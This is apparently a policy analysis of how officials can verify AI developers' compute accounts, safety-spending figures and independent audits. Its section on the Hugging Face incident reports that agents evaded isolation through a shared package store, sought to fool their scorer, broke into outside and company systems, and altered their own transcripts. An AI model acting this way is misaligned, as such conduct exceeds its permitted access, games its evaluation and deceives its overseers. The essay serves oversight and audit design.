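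Baker and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Jia and others and a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit for the idea of repeating random segments. The literature also cites Shavit's paper as an early source for the idea of having chips log their activity for later inspection. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defined a "proof of training data" as any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier which data produced a set of weights. Such a proof could also verify how much compute the training took.

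Choi and colleagues developed methods to guard against developers fabricating the saved copies. One method makes the developer commit in advance to the random numbers used in training. Another lets a verifier test whether a saved copy fits the data it was supposedly just trained on unusually well, because models temporarily do this with data they were recently trained on. Their procedures caught all the attacks that earlier researchers had published, which is encouraging, but new attacks might still succeed.

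More recent projects have made the idea practical for small models. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a language model whose training anyone can repeat step by step, with exactly matching results, on several kinds of ordinary hardware. However, the core calculations ran several times slower than usual, which a frontier developer would hardly accept for a $125 million run. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combines quick tests of a model's behaviour during training with occasional repeats, and reports that this adds little work for the developer. It tested models with up to 2 billion parameters, while the model in the example has 500 times as many.

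Cryptographers can in theory prove that a calculation took place without revealing its contents, so nobody would need to repeat it. For routine training of large models, such proofs still take a lot of computation and are hard to use, according to *OVIG* (2026). For now, anyone who repeats the training to check a report needs the developer's weights, data and code, which are among its most valuable secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore proposed doing this work in a data centre that both sides trust, and estimated that re-running part of the training was one to five years away.

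Even a perfect repeat would confirm only the declared run. It would tell officials nothing about the other 71,000 chips.

### Hardware that checks without revealing

The strongest proposals would let officials check everything the chips do without seeing the developer's secrets. One version uses confidential computing. The developer and the government each supply encrypted information, and the chip runs only a program that both have approved and releases only the agreed result, such as "the declared runs account for at least 95 percent of operations". UK AISI has used this kind of hardware in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, but for safety tests rather than counting compute.

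Another version uses separate devices that read a sample of the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work. Each side could inspect the devices, and some could be fitted to existing data centres. Baker and colleagues warn that close monitoring might require a device for nearly every chip, so millions would have to be made and installed. They also warn that the most thorough monitoring would need new designs for the hardware around the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes such a system, expects it to take considerable time to build, but says less secure versions could still help a government regulate companies at home. That seems reasonable, since a company may be less able than a hostile state to defeat the hardware, and may have more to lose from being caught.

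None of this hardware would detect chips that a developer keeps at an undeclared site. To find those, officials would need sales records, site data or information from insiders. Many people work on large projects, and any of them might know about a cluster missing from a report. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini.

### A ledger of chip-hours

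For now, officials could get a long way by asking for a ledger that accounts for every chip. In the example, 100,000 chips over 90 days provide 216 million chip-hours. The developer might divide them like this:

| Use | Chip-hours | What officials could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| The reported training run | 62.5 million | The model's size and training data |
| Serving customers | 90 million | Sales and numbers of requests |
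| Experiments and other research | 45 million | Internal schedules and staff accounts |
| Idle or failed | 18.5 million | Maintenance records and power use |
| **Total** | **216 million** | **Cloud invoices and site power** |

As with the template for test results, a developer filling in the ledger could not hide something just by leaving it out. If it had secretly trained a second model, it would have to make a false statement, either by counting those chip-hours in another row or by understating the total. Officials should still be careful about small percentages, because an error of 10 percent in the total is 21.6 million chip-hours, enough for a run a third as large as the reported one.

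Developers would need to fill in the ledger in the same way for officials to compare their entries. In 2020, AI researchers proposed that one or more developers account in great detail for the compute used in a single project, to find out whether a common method was feasible. They did not want equally detailed accounts from every developer, because the work has a cost and the results might be hard for non-experts to use. A frontier developer could still volunteer for such a trial, and a government could use the result to decide how much detail to ask of the others.

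The row for experiments would remain the hardest to check. Power readings might eventually show that chips were training something, but not why, so a government couldn't use them to catch a developer that labelled one kind of research as another. A claim about the share of compute given to safety depends on those labels.

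## What does a report of safety spending show?

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to look for ways to control AI systems more intelligent than any human. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". OpenAI made this pledge to the public rather than to a government, but officials read such pledges too. A fifth of a leading developer's compute sounded like a serious commitment, but OpenAI disbanded the team ten months after announcing it.

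The wording left open how much compute OpenAI had promised. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a source who said that nobody told the team whether it would get 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth. If the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, the first reading gives the team 80 units over four years and the second gives it 20. The third also gives it about 20, but mostly in the fourth year, so nobody could have shown before 2027 that OpenAI was breaking its promise.

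The words "to date" also mattered, because they tied the promise to the compute OpenAI had in 2023. If a company's compute quadruples every year, 20 percent of the first year's compute equals 5 percent of the second year's and 0.3 percent of the fourth year's.

About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received close to 20 percent. Its compute came from OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Kahn's sources, who spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, while one said it had existed from the start. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said publicly when he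 resigned that they had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike. They thanked him, agreed that safety work had to keep up with each new model, and described a plan to focus on testing models in development. The passages that Kahn quotes from their reply do not mention the 20 percent.

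This is fairly strong evidence that the team did not get a fifth of the compute while it existed. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI broke its promise as worded, since the company had three years left to keep it and had promised the compute to an effort that other teams could continue. If OpenAI had promised a minimum number of chip-hours each quarter, the team's staff could have seen within three months whether it was keeping that promise.

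### What the 2026 figures measure

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development in the week of 13–20 July went to safety work. This included alignment, evaluations and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). The estimate excludes compute used to serve customers.

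Anthropic also gave a figure of 12 percent, which journalists have interpreted in three ways. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* and Infobae describe it as safety's share of the compute for AI-driven research (research that AI agents carry out). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead says that AI-driven research used 12 percent of all research compute, which would make the figure a measure of automation. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, written for Bloomberg, says that 6 to 12 percent of computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research.

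Mint's interpretation is the most likely. Ghaffary's range fits it, with 6 percent for research as a whole and 12 percent for one type, although "monitoring" is too narrow a word for the work Infobae lists. If Mint is right, AI-driven research used at most about half of Anthropic's research compute, because 12 percent of a larger share would exceed the 6 percent of all research compute that went to safety. If AI-driven research used a quarter, safety's share of the remaining research compute was 4 percent. Officials could avoid this guesswork by asking for the underlying chip-hours.

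Business Today reports that Anthropic calls the estimates conservative and says compute is an imperfect measure of safety investment, because some safety research depends more on people than on chips. The week it measured ended three days before Anthropic began searching its test transcripts for break-ins, so the estimate leaves out that work. The share can also change when the amount of safety work doesn't. If safety uses 6 out of 100 units of compute and a new training run adds 50 units, the share falls from 6 to 4 percent. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its figures to shift if developers coordinated to slow down, and that it plans to let embedded evaluators monitor those figures.

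After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI introduced a system to monitor its riskiest work. The company said in August 2026 that the system added about 20 percent to the compute cost of the work it covered. It also said it would not bill customers for this, according to *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (Constantin, 2026). If the system covers a tenth of OpenAI's compute, it adds about 2 percent to the company's total compute cost.

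Mathur reports that Anthropic assigned more than 100 employees to safety projects in November, after dozens of technical staff had moved to safety work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. The projects concern alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. To judge how large a shift this is, an official would need to know how many technical staff Anthropic has, how many worked on safety before, and how long the transfers will last.

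| Figure | Work counted | Measured against | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 20% (2023) | Superalignment | Compute secured by July 2023 | Four years, divided in an unstated way |
| Anthropic's 6% | Safety work | All AI research compute | 13–20 July 2026 |
| Anthropic's 12% | Probably safety work by AI agents | Compute for AI-driven research | 13–20 July 2026 |
| OpenAI's 20% (2026) | Monitoring | Compute cost of the monitored work | From August 2026 |

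These percentages can't be ranked, because a single company could truthfully report both OpenAI's 20 percent for monitoring and Anthropic's 6 percent for safety work.

### One budget, several percentages

Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on compute in a quarter. (Anthropic spent nearly that much on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.) Half goes to serving customers and half to research. Safety research takes $0.3 billion and monitoring $0.5 billion.

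| What the developer counts as safety | Share of all compute | Share of research compute |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research only ($0.3 billion) | 3% | 6% |
| Safety research and monitoring ($0.8 billion) | 8% | 16% |

All four numbers are calculated correctly, and a developer that wants to look careful will choose 16 percent. But that figure counts all monitoring as research spending, even monitoring of customers' requests. If $0.3 billion of the monitoring is for customers' requests and $0.2 billion is for the company's own research agents, the $0.3 billion belongs in the customers' half of the budget, which leaves $0.5 billion out of $5 billion for research, or 10 percent. The developer could also follow OpenAI and report monitoring as an overhead. If the monitoring covers $2.5 billion of work, it adds 20 percent to the cost of that work.

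Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on compute for customers in 2025, though it calls its figures for the company somewhat speculative. If the split was similar in July 2026, the 6 percent of research compute was about 3.6 percent of research and customer compute combined. An official with the actual amounts for that week could calculate the share more accurately.

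Compute is also an incomplete measure of spending because it leaves out salaries. Epoch AI found that MiniMax spent $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025, compared with $142 million on research compute. A safety team that mostly reads and thinks about transcripts could cost a lot and hardly show up in a compute report.

### Work that is good for safety and for business

In the example, everyone agreed which research was about safety. In practice, the same work often makes a model both safer and more useful. Mathur reports that, to improve alignment, Anthropic is improving its reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks in which a model learns by trial and error. A model that can't cheat on these tasks may be less inclined to deceive people, and it will probably also be better at the tasks customers pay for.

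If the developer in the example spends $0.4 billion on such environments and counts all of it as safety, safety research rises from 6 to 14 percent of research compute. The developer could report either percentage without being obviously dishonest. The intentions of the staff don't determine whether the work counts as safety research, because two teams could run the same experiment for different reasons.

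Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose counting any work that improves capabilities at all as capability research, even if it also improves safety. They want to slow AI development by moving compute to other uses, so they worry mainly about companies passing off capability research as something else. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, similarly would rather count harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up AI progress. They think it matters little how a company classifies a job that uses hardly any compute. They want a definition that still works when companies reframe their projects to get around it, and that experts would apply in roughly the same way.

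A strict rule makes overstatement harder, but it can also discourage good work. Because the practice environments would count as capability research, a developer that wants credit for safety may neglect them and choose a less useful project that earns credit. Officials could avoid some of this by creating a separate category for work that serves both safety and capabilities. The developer would then report the $0.4 billion separately, and officials could decide how much weight to give it.

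### Relabelling

Once reporting high safety spending brings rewards, developers may find it easier to relabel other research as safety research than to change the research they do. Zhao Chen, Zhikuo Liu, Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato and Daniel Yi Xu measured this kind of behaviour among Chinese firms in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (2021). China cut the income tax rate from 25 to 15 percent for companies that qualified as high-tech, and one condition was that they spend a minimum share of sales on research and development. From 2008 the minimum was 6 percent for small firms, 4 percent for medium-sized ones and 3 percent for large ones.

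The authors used tax records to examine what firms reported around these thresholds. An unusually large number reported research spending just above the minimum, and few reported spending just below it. Firms could have done a bit more research in order to qualify, so the authors also looked at other administrative expenses, which a firm could fairly easily relabel as research. Relative to sales, these expenses dropped abruptly at the thresholds. A firm that had really added research would have had no reason to cut them there. By fitting an economic model to these patterns, the authors estimated that relabelling accounted for 24.2 percent of reported research spending.

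That percentage doesn't carry over to AI developers, who don't get a tax cut for reaching a particular safety share. But the study shows what could happen if governments rewarded one. If officials asked the developer in the example to spend 10 percent of its research compute on safety research, it would have to add $0.2 billion to its reported safety spending. It could do that by running new safety experiments or by relabeling jobs it was running anyway. Relabeling costs a careless developer no more than a careful one, so it can't produce separation.

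Officials could look for the same pattern that revealed relabelling by the Chinese firms. If spending on safety research rises by $0.2 billion in the quarter a target takes effect, while spending in another category falls by the same amount and the same jobs keep running, the developer has probably relabelled those jobs as safety research. There are too few frontier developers for statistics on thresholds to be much use, so officials would need records of individual jobs.

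### Money that changes nothing

Officials may learn little about a developer's priorities even from a correctly labelled expense, because the company might have paid for it anyway. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to monitor its agents after the Hugging Face break-in, since another break-in could have driven away customers or brought lawsuits. Officials should still count this spending when judging how dangerous the company's systems are, but they should mostly ignore it when judging whether the company will accept losses for the sake of safety.

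Officials need a baseline to see what has changed. A company could announce that it had moved 5 percent of its compute to safety. If it had previously used 2 percent, it now uses 7 percent. But "5 percent" could also mean that it raised a $300 million safety budget by 5 percent, or $15 million.

Growth makes the baseline more important. You finds that Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer that keeps safety at 6 percent of research compute quadruples its safety spending without changing its priorities, provided that research's share of the budget stays the same. If it keeps the dollar amount of safety spending fixed instead, safety's share falls to 1.5 percent within a year. Officials therefore need both the dollar amount and the share.

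Governments also need to know what the spending achieved. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of how a frontier developer might divide its compute. It assumes that half of safety learning happens without dedicated compute and that the other half has diminishing returns. Under these assumptions, doubling safety research from 5 to 10 percent of compute speeds up safety learning by only about a fifth. The true relation is unknown, but doubling the budget is unlikely to double safety. The Superalignment team published experiments on getting a less powerful model to control a more powerful one, despite a shortage of chips.

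Counts of results are also hard to interpret. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Mathur. A large number could reflect a thorough search or weak systems, and one serious flaw could matter more than thousands of small ones. Mint reports that the company's monitor checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents in August and blocked about one in 47,000. That is roughly 21,000 blocked decisions, but an official can't tell how many the monitor should have blocked. An outside tester could learn more by planting a few hundred harmful actions and counting how many the monitor caught.

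### A report that an auditor could test

Officials could avoid the choice of percentages by asking for the amounts. Leaving aside idle chips, the developer in the example might report these amounts.

| Category | This quarter ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 4.7 |
| Monitoring customers' use | 0.3 |
| Capability research | 4.1 |
| Research for both capability and safety | 0.4 |
| Monitoring the company's own research | 0.2 |
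| Safety research | 0.3 |
| **Total** | **10.0** |

Officials can calculate any of the earlier shares from these rows. To compare companies or quarters, they also need every developer to use the same categories and period. Short periods are better, because a company can quickly move compute back. Gan quotes Anthropic's prospectus, which calls the company's compute "a single, fungible pool". The report should show previous quarters alongside the current one, and if a definition changes, the developer should recalculate the old figures.

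Dean and Larsen describe the records a company would need to produce such a table. Each computing job gets a log entry that records who ran it, which chips it used and for how long, along with the code and data if it is a research job. If an AI agent started the job, the entry also identifies the agent. The company then sorts the jobs into categories, partly with AI and partly by hand, and converts the hours on different chips to a common unit. Staff should label a job when they start it, so that the company can't wait to see which total falls short and then label jobs to make up the difference. If somebody changes the label later, the log should keep both labels and the reason for the change.

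Every two weeks the company would publish its totals and methods, its estimated error rate, and any discrepancies that an outside auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe about 30 projects outside capability research, chosen at random with more weight given to projects that use more compute. The auditor should draw this sample after the period ends. The auditor should also read the code and talk to the researchers, since a company that mislabelled a project would presumably write a misleading description too.

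Suppose the auditor makes 30 random draws from the compute that the developer labelled as safety research. If a quarter of that compute were mislabelled, the auditor would almost certainly find an example. If 5 percent were, the chance would be 79 percent. Thirty draws would give only a rough estimate of how much was mislabelled, however. If 7 of the 30 were capability research, the true proportion could plausibly be from 12 to 41 percent, so the developer's real spending on safety research would be between $0.18 billion and $0.26 billion instead of $0.3 billion. If 70 of 300 draws were capability research, the range would narrow to 19 to 28 percent.

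Some ways of misleading officials would not show up in that sample. A developer could do capability research on someone else's chips and leave it out of the log. If the developer in the example moved $2 billion of its capability research to a partner, safety's share of its reported research would rise from 6 to 10 percent without any additional safety work. Dean and Larsen point out that such misreporting can happen without any intent to deceive. They recommend that each report state that the company has not used outside compute in this way or misclassified capability research, so that hiding either would require a false statement.

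### What a minimum share would require

Gan writes that the AI Futures Project, the group behind Dean and Larsen's proposal, has also proposed minimum shares of compute for customers and for "transparent safety research". The safety share would be easier to check if the research were transparent, because outsiders could read it and judge whether it was about safety. They would still need the job logs to know how much compute it used. Gan also mentions a 2024 proposal by Bengio and colleagues that at least a third of AI research budgets go to safety and ethical use. Budgets include salaries, so officials couldn't check that minimum with compute records alone.

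Gan compares ways of increasing safety research in a model where officials can see and enforce how a developer divides its compute. The paper acknowledges that safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research in practice and can itself advance capabilities. Even if all research were labeled correctly, officials would need to know more than the safety share, because the effect depends on where the extra compute comes from. In Gan's model, taking it from capability research delays new capabilities, but taking it from customers does not. If the developer in the example raises safety research from $0.3 billion to $0.8 billion, the safety share is 8 percent of all its compute in either case. Officials would have to compare the other rows with the previous quarter's to see which use of compute had been cut.

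The timing of the spending also matters. Gan finds that a developer funding safety research at customers' expense should generally do more of it early, relative to the compute customers get, because knowledge gained early reduces more of the later danger. A developer could meet an annual minimum and still leave most of the work until December. To detect this, officials would need figures for shorter periods and a record of which models the developer was building in each.

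A limit on capability research may be easier to check than a minimum for safety. The blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a 15 percent cap. With a cap, officials have to decide whether the remaining work improves capabilities, but not whether it is good safety research. They also have to look for hidden capability research in every other category, including the compute that supposedly serves customers.

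The two measures also need different levels of accuracy. Dean and Larsen think a determined company could get round their basic method, but that extra checks could limit the error to about 6 percent. If they mean 6 percent of all compute, the method could easily confirm a change like the one in their illustration, where capability research falls from 64 to 19 percent of the total. But in the same illustration, research that doesn't advance capabilities starts at only 4 percent of compute, so an error of that size could be larger than the whole safety budget.

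## Who can check a developer's account, and how independent are they?

Someone has to read the job logs and question the researchers whose work they describe. A government can rely on its own testing institute, an auditor that the developer pays, employees who speak out, or an embedded evaluator. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside the developer with access similar to that of the developer's own risk staff.

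| Checker | Access | Skill | Who could penalise it for bad news | Power to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Models that developers agree to lend | Depends on budget and staff | The government it belongs to | Needs the government's consent |
| Paid auditor | Set by its contract | Strong on procedures, often newer to AI | The developer, by hiring someone else | Usually reports only to its client |
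| Embedded evaluator | Close to that of the developer's risk staff | High, but with few people | The developer, by ending its access | Usually subject to redaction |
| Employee | Deep, but mostly limited to their own work | High | The employer | Often limited by contract |

### How closely a checker looks

If a developer tells officials that it has searched its records and found no other break-ins by its models, an outsider who endorses that statement may have done a great deal of work or very little.

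| What the checker did | What it could have caught |
|---|---|
| Read the developer's report | A gap in the argument, such as no description of the search |
| Questioned staff and read internal papers | A search narrower than the report implied |
| Examined transcripts the developer picked | A misleading description of those transcripts |
| Picked transcripts from the full records | Break-ins the developer missed or left out |
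| Planted fake break-ins and repeated the search | A search too weak to find real ones |

Nobody could have learned from reading Anthropic's July report, for instance, that its search had missed a set of transcripts.

Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance. For limited assurance, they mostly ask questions and compare figures, and conclude only that they saw nothing to suggest the report is wrong. For reasonable assurance, they test records and controls until they can say the report is right in all important respects. An official who hears that an outsider has "reviewed" a safety report should find out which level the review resembles. Many reviews are closer to limited assurance. For example, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, drew on Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions, a draft of an internal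 review, and five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of its February 2026 report. This is much more than the public got, but it consists largely of Anthropic's own statements.

### The governments' own testers

In early November 2026, CAISSI had no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISSI's parent institute has filled in since. CAISSI had also stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

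Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the AI companies. Others think it might bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could happen, and a foreign official who receives a CAISSI finding would want to know who had edited it.

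CAISI's budget is about an eighth of UK AISI's, which would put the British figure near $80 million. UK AISI has also published unwelcome findings about both leading American developers this year, including the attacks by Mythos 5 on real targets and GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in simulations. But it is also part of a government that wants AI companies to invest in the country, and it depends on developers for access to their models. More money wouldn't solve every skills problem either. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely AI agents act. A tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made on the way.

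Suppose a developer tells CAISSI in confidence that its next model can't help anyone build a biological weapon. If the centre can't test the model, it has little reason to believe the statement. Confidentiality also excludes other people who might spot a falsehood. If each knowledgeable reader has a 5 percent chance of noticing and reporting a false claim, the chance of exposure is 64 percent for a public report with 20 such readers, compared with 10 percent for a confidential one read by two officials.

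The confidential report still has some value because it gives officials a dated statement to compare with later evidence, and it may warn them about something they would otherwise miss. With little effort, they could make it more useful by asking the developer's permission to show it to someone who can test its claims, such as UK AISI or an evaluator already inside the company.

### The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack

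The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 led to an unusually well-documented outside check. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra are at METR, and Greenblatt is at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their 91-page report came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page report (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). They did not see OpenAI's report beforehand, and the agreed scope excluded confirming what it said. Officials can therefore compare the two accounts, but they can't treat the investigation as an audit of OpenAI's report.

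The trouble began with ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the targets can't be broken into that way. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found that they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. They used the store to look for ways to fool the automated scorer. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Many had written in their reasoning that this was outside their task.

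The investigators' main difficulty was incomplete evidence. During their first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how much was missing, they took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and tried to trace each one to its author. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and found that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the activity. It then invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen using a simple search method that they could inspect. This time they traced 99 of 100 messages to an agent in the set, although parts of many transcripts were still missing.

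With the larger set, the investigators also discovered that some agents had tampered with their own records, so that at least 96 transcripts showed one command when the agent had run another. All the cases were small tests, but Wijk and colleagues could not rule out subtler tampering. OpenAI had originally planned a single two-day visit. If it had kept to that plan, the public would have received an outside account based on a minority of the evidence.

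The investigators' access and scope were limited. They could not run the research model behind about 95 percent of the agents, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. They had to take OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted, though they saw no sign of redaction. They did not examine similar behaviour in training since May, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or the company's safeguards and planned fixes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had asked for a broader investigation that would study whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work.

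In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI discusses its safeguards and admits that it missed several warning signs before the attack, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes. The report adds that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate key findings. But METR and Redwood did not check whether the report's list of missed signs was complete.

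There was also so much evidence that the investigators had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that accounted for about 5 percent of the agents involved in the attack. The model made errors and sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The analysis used about $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI provided free. Buying that much computing would take 4 percent of CAISSI's annual budget, not counting salaries.

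METR took no other payment, but OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the scope and terms of the work. OpenAI allowed the investigators to print only thirty excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning. They say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also write that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders next time, and that this affected judgement calls in drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions.

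In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one commenter argued that these terms meant nobody should call the report independent, and wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a crash. The investigators did lack that kind of access and freedom, but they published evidence that OpenAI left out. As *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* points out, OpenAI's report contains almost none of the models' own reasoning, which makes it much harder to judge why the agents acted as they did.

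### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the method

METR has also published two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, with different levels of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. The reviewers made small changes after Anthropic commented but kept their conclusions. According to thezvi's summary, METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

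If METR accepts a conclusion despite doubts about the method, its agreement applies only to the models it considered. A developer could use the same method on a more dangerous model and again rate the risk "low", this time wrongly. Officials should therefore ask whether the developer has fixed the method before they rely on its next result.

The second review concerned the risk that AI systems will automate AI research. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent commentary, Anthropic still rated this risk "low" but was less confident because its models had nearly reached the maximum score on its best tests. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought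 it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

Readers can't fully follow how METR reached this view. A related METR study estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Anthropic redacted its analysis of what might slow this down, and quotes METR as saying that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk were redacted. Because METR had secured the right to say so, officials at least know that something important is missing and can ask Anthropic to let them read those pages in confidence.

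### Who is inside, and on what terms

Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to admitting embedded evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* gives the main terms:

- Six METR employees get access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team.
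- Anthropic's staff may tell them almost anything, except for users' data, legal matters and details of model architecture.
- METR will publish its analysis, which may cover risk levels, incidents or company practices.
- Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can request redactions in a few categories defined beforehand.

Without the veto, the terms are better than those Jurkovic and colleagues worked under. Anthropic says commercial reasons prevent it from publishing some information about compute and training, so evaluators could be especially useful there. For instance, they might confirm that safety work used 6 percent of research compute, without disclosing the total.

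But the security specialist Jacob Krell says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. METR's reports will be more useful to officials if they list what the team didn't have time to examine.

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, a consulting firm, raises more doubts about independence. Anthropic named Accenture its first embedded evaluator and will fund its work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't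 hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough that it may not depend on Anthropic, but the people running the joint business would probably not welcome a damning evaluation.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and has been in early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers by their access and whether they need permission to publish. An official who reads that an evaluator raised no concerns should check its tier, because an evaluator that needs permission may have raised concerns that were never published.

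OpenAI's commitment raises the same questions about who is inside, what they may not see, who pays them and who can stop them from publishing. METR has worked at OpenAI before, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An evaluator that works with several developers can compare them, and it has less to lose if one of them shuts it out. But the Associated Press observes that the companies can still limit evaluators' access or stop working with them altogether.

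### Who picks the auditor, and who pays

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much the choice of paymaster can matter. Industrial plants there with a high potential to pollute had to send the regulator an audit every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative over two years, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Of 473 plants, they randomly selected 233 for a new system:

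1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
3. Technical staff repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air. Independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. In response, the plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary), and the worst polluters cut the most. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the difference came from their incentives rather than their honesty or skill.

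Under the White House Accord, each signatory hires its own auditor, as in Gujarat's old system, but in Gujarat the regulator at least received the audits. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to explain how they use outside evaluators but does not require an audit. SB 1047, which the state's governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to hire an auditor every year. Neither measure stops developers from choosing their own auditors.

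There is a reasonable case for letting developers choose their auditors. A commentary by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that this avoids the familiar problems of government licensing while still having a specialist examine developers' claims. Few organisations know how to evaluate a frontier model, and a random draw might select a poor one. A developer also has to trust its auditor with secrets worth billions of dollars. Gujarat's audits were compulsory, whereas a developer that disliked its assigned auditor could abandon a voluntary agreement.

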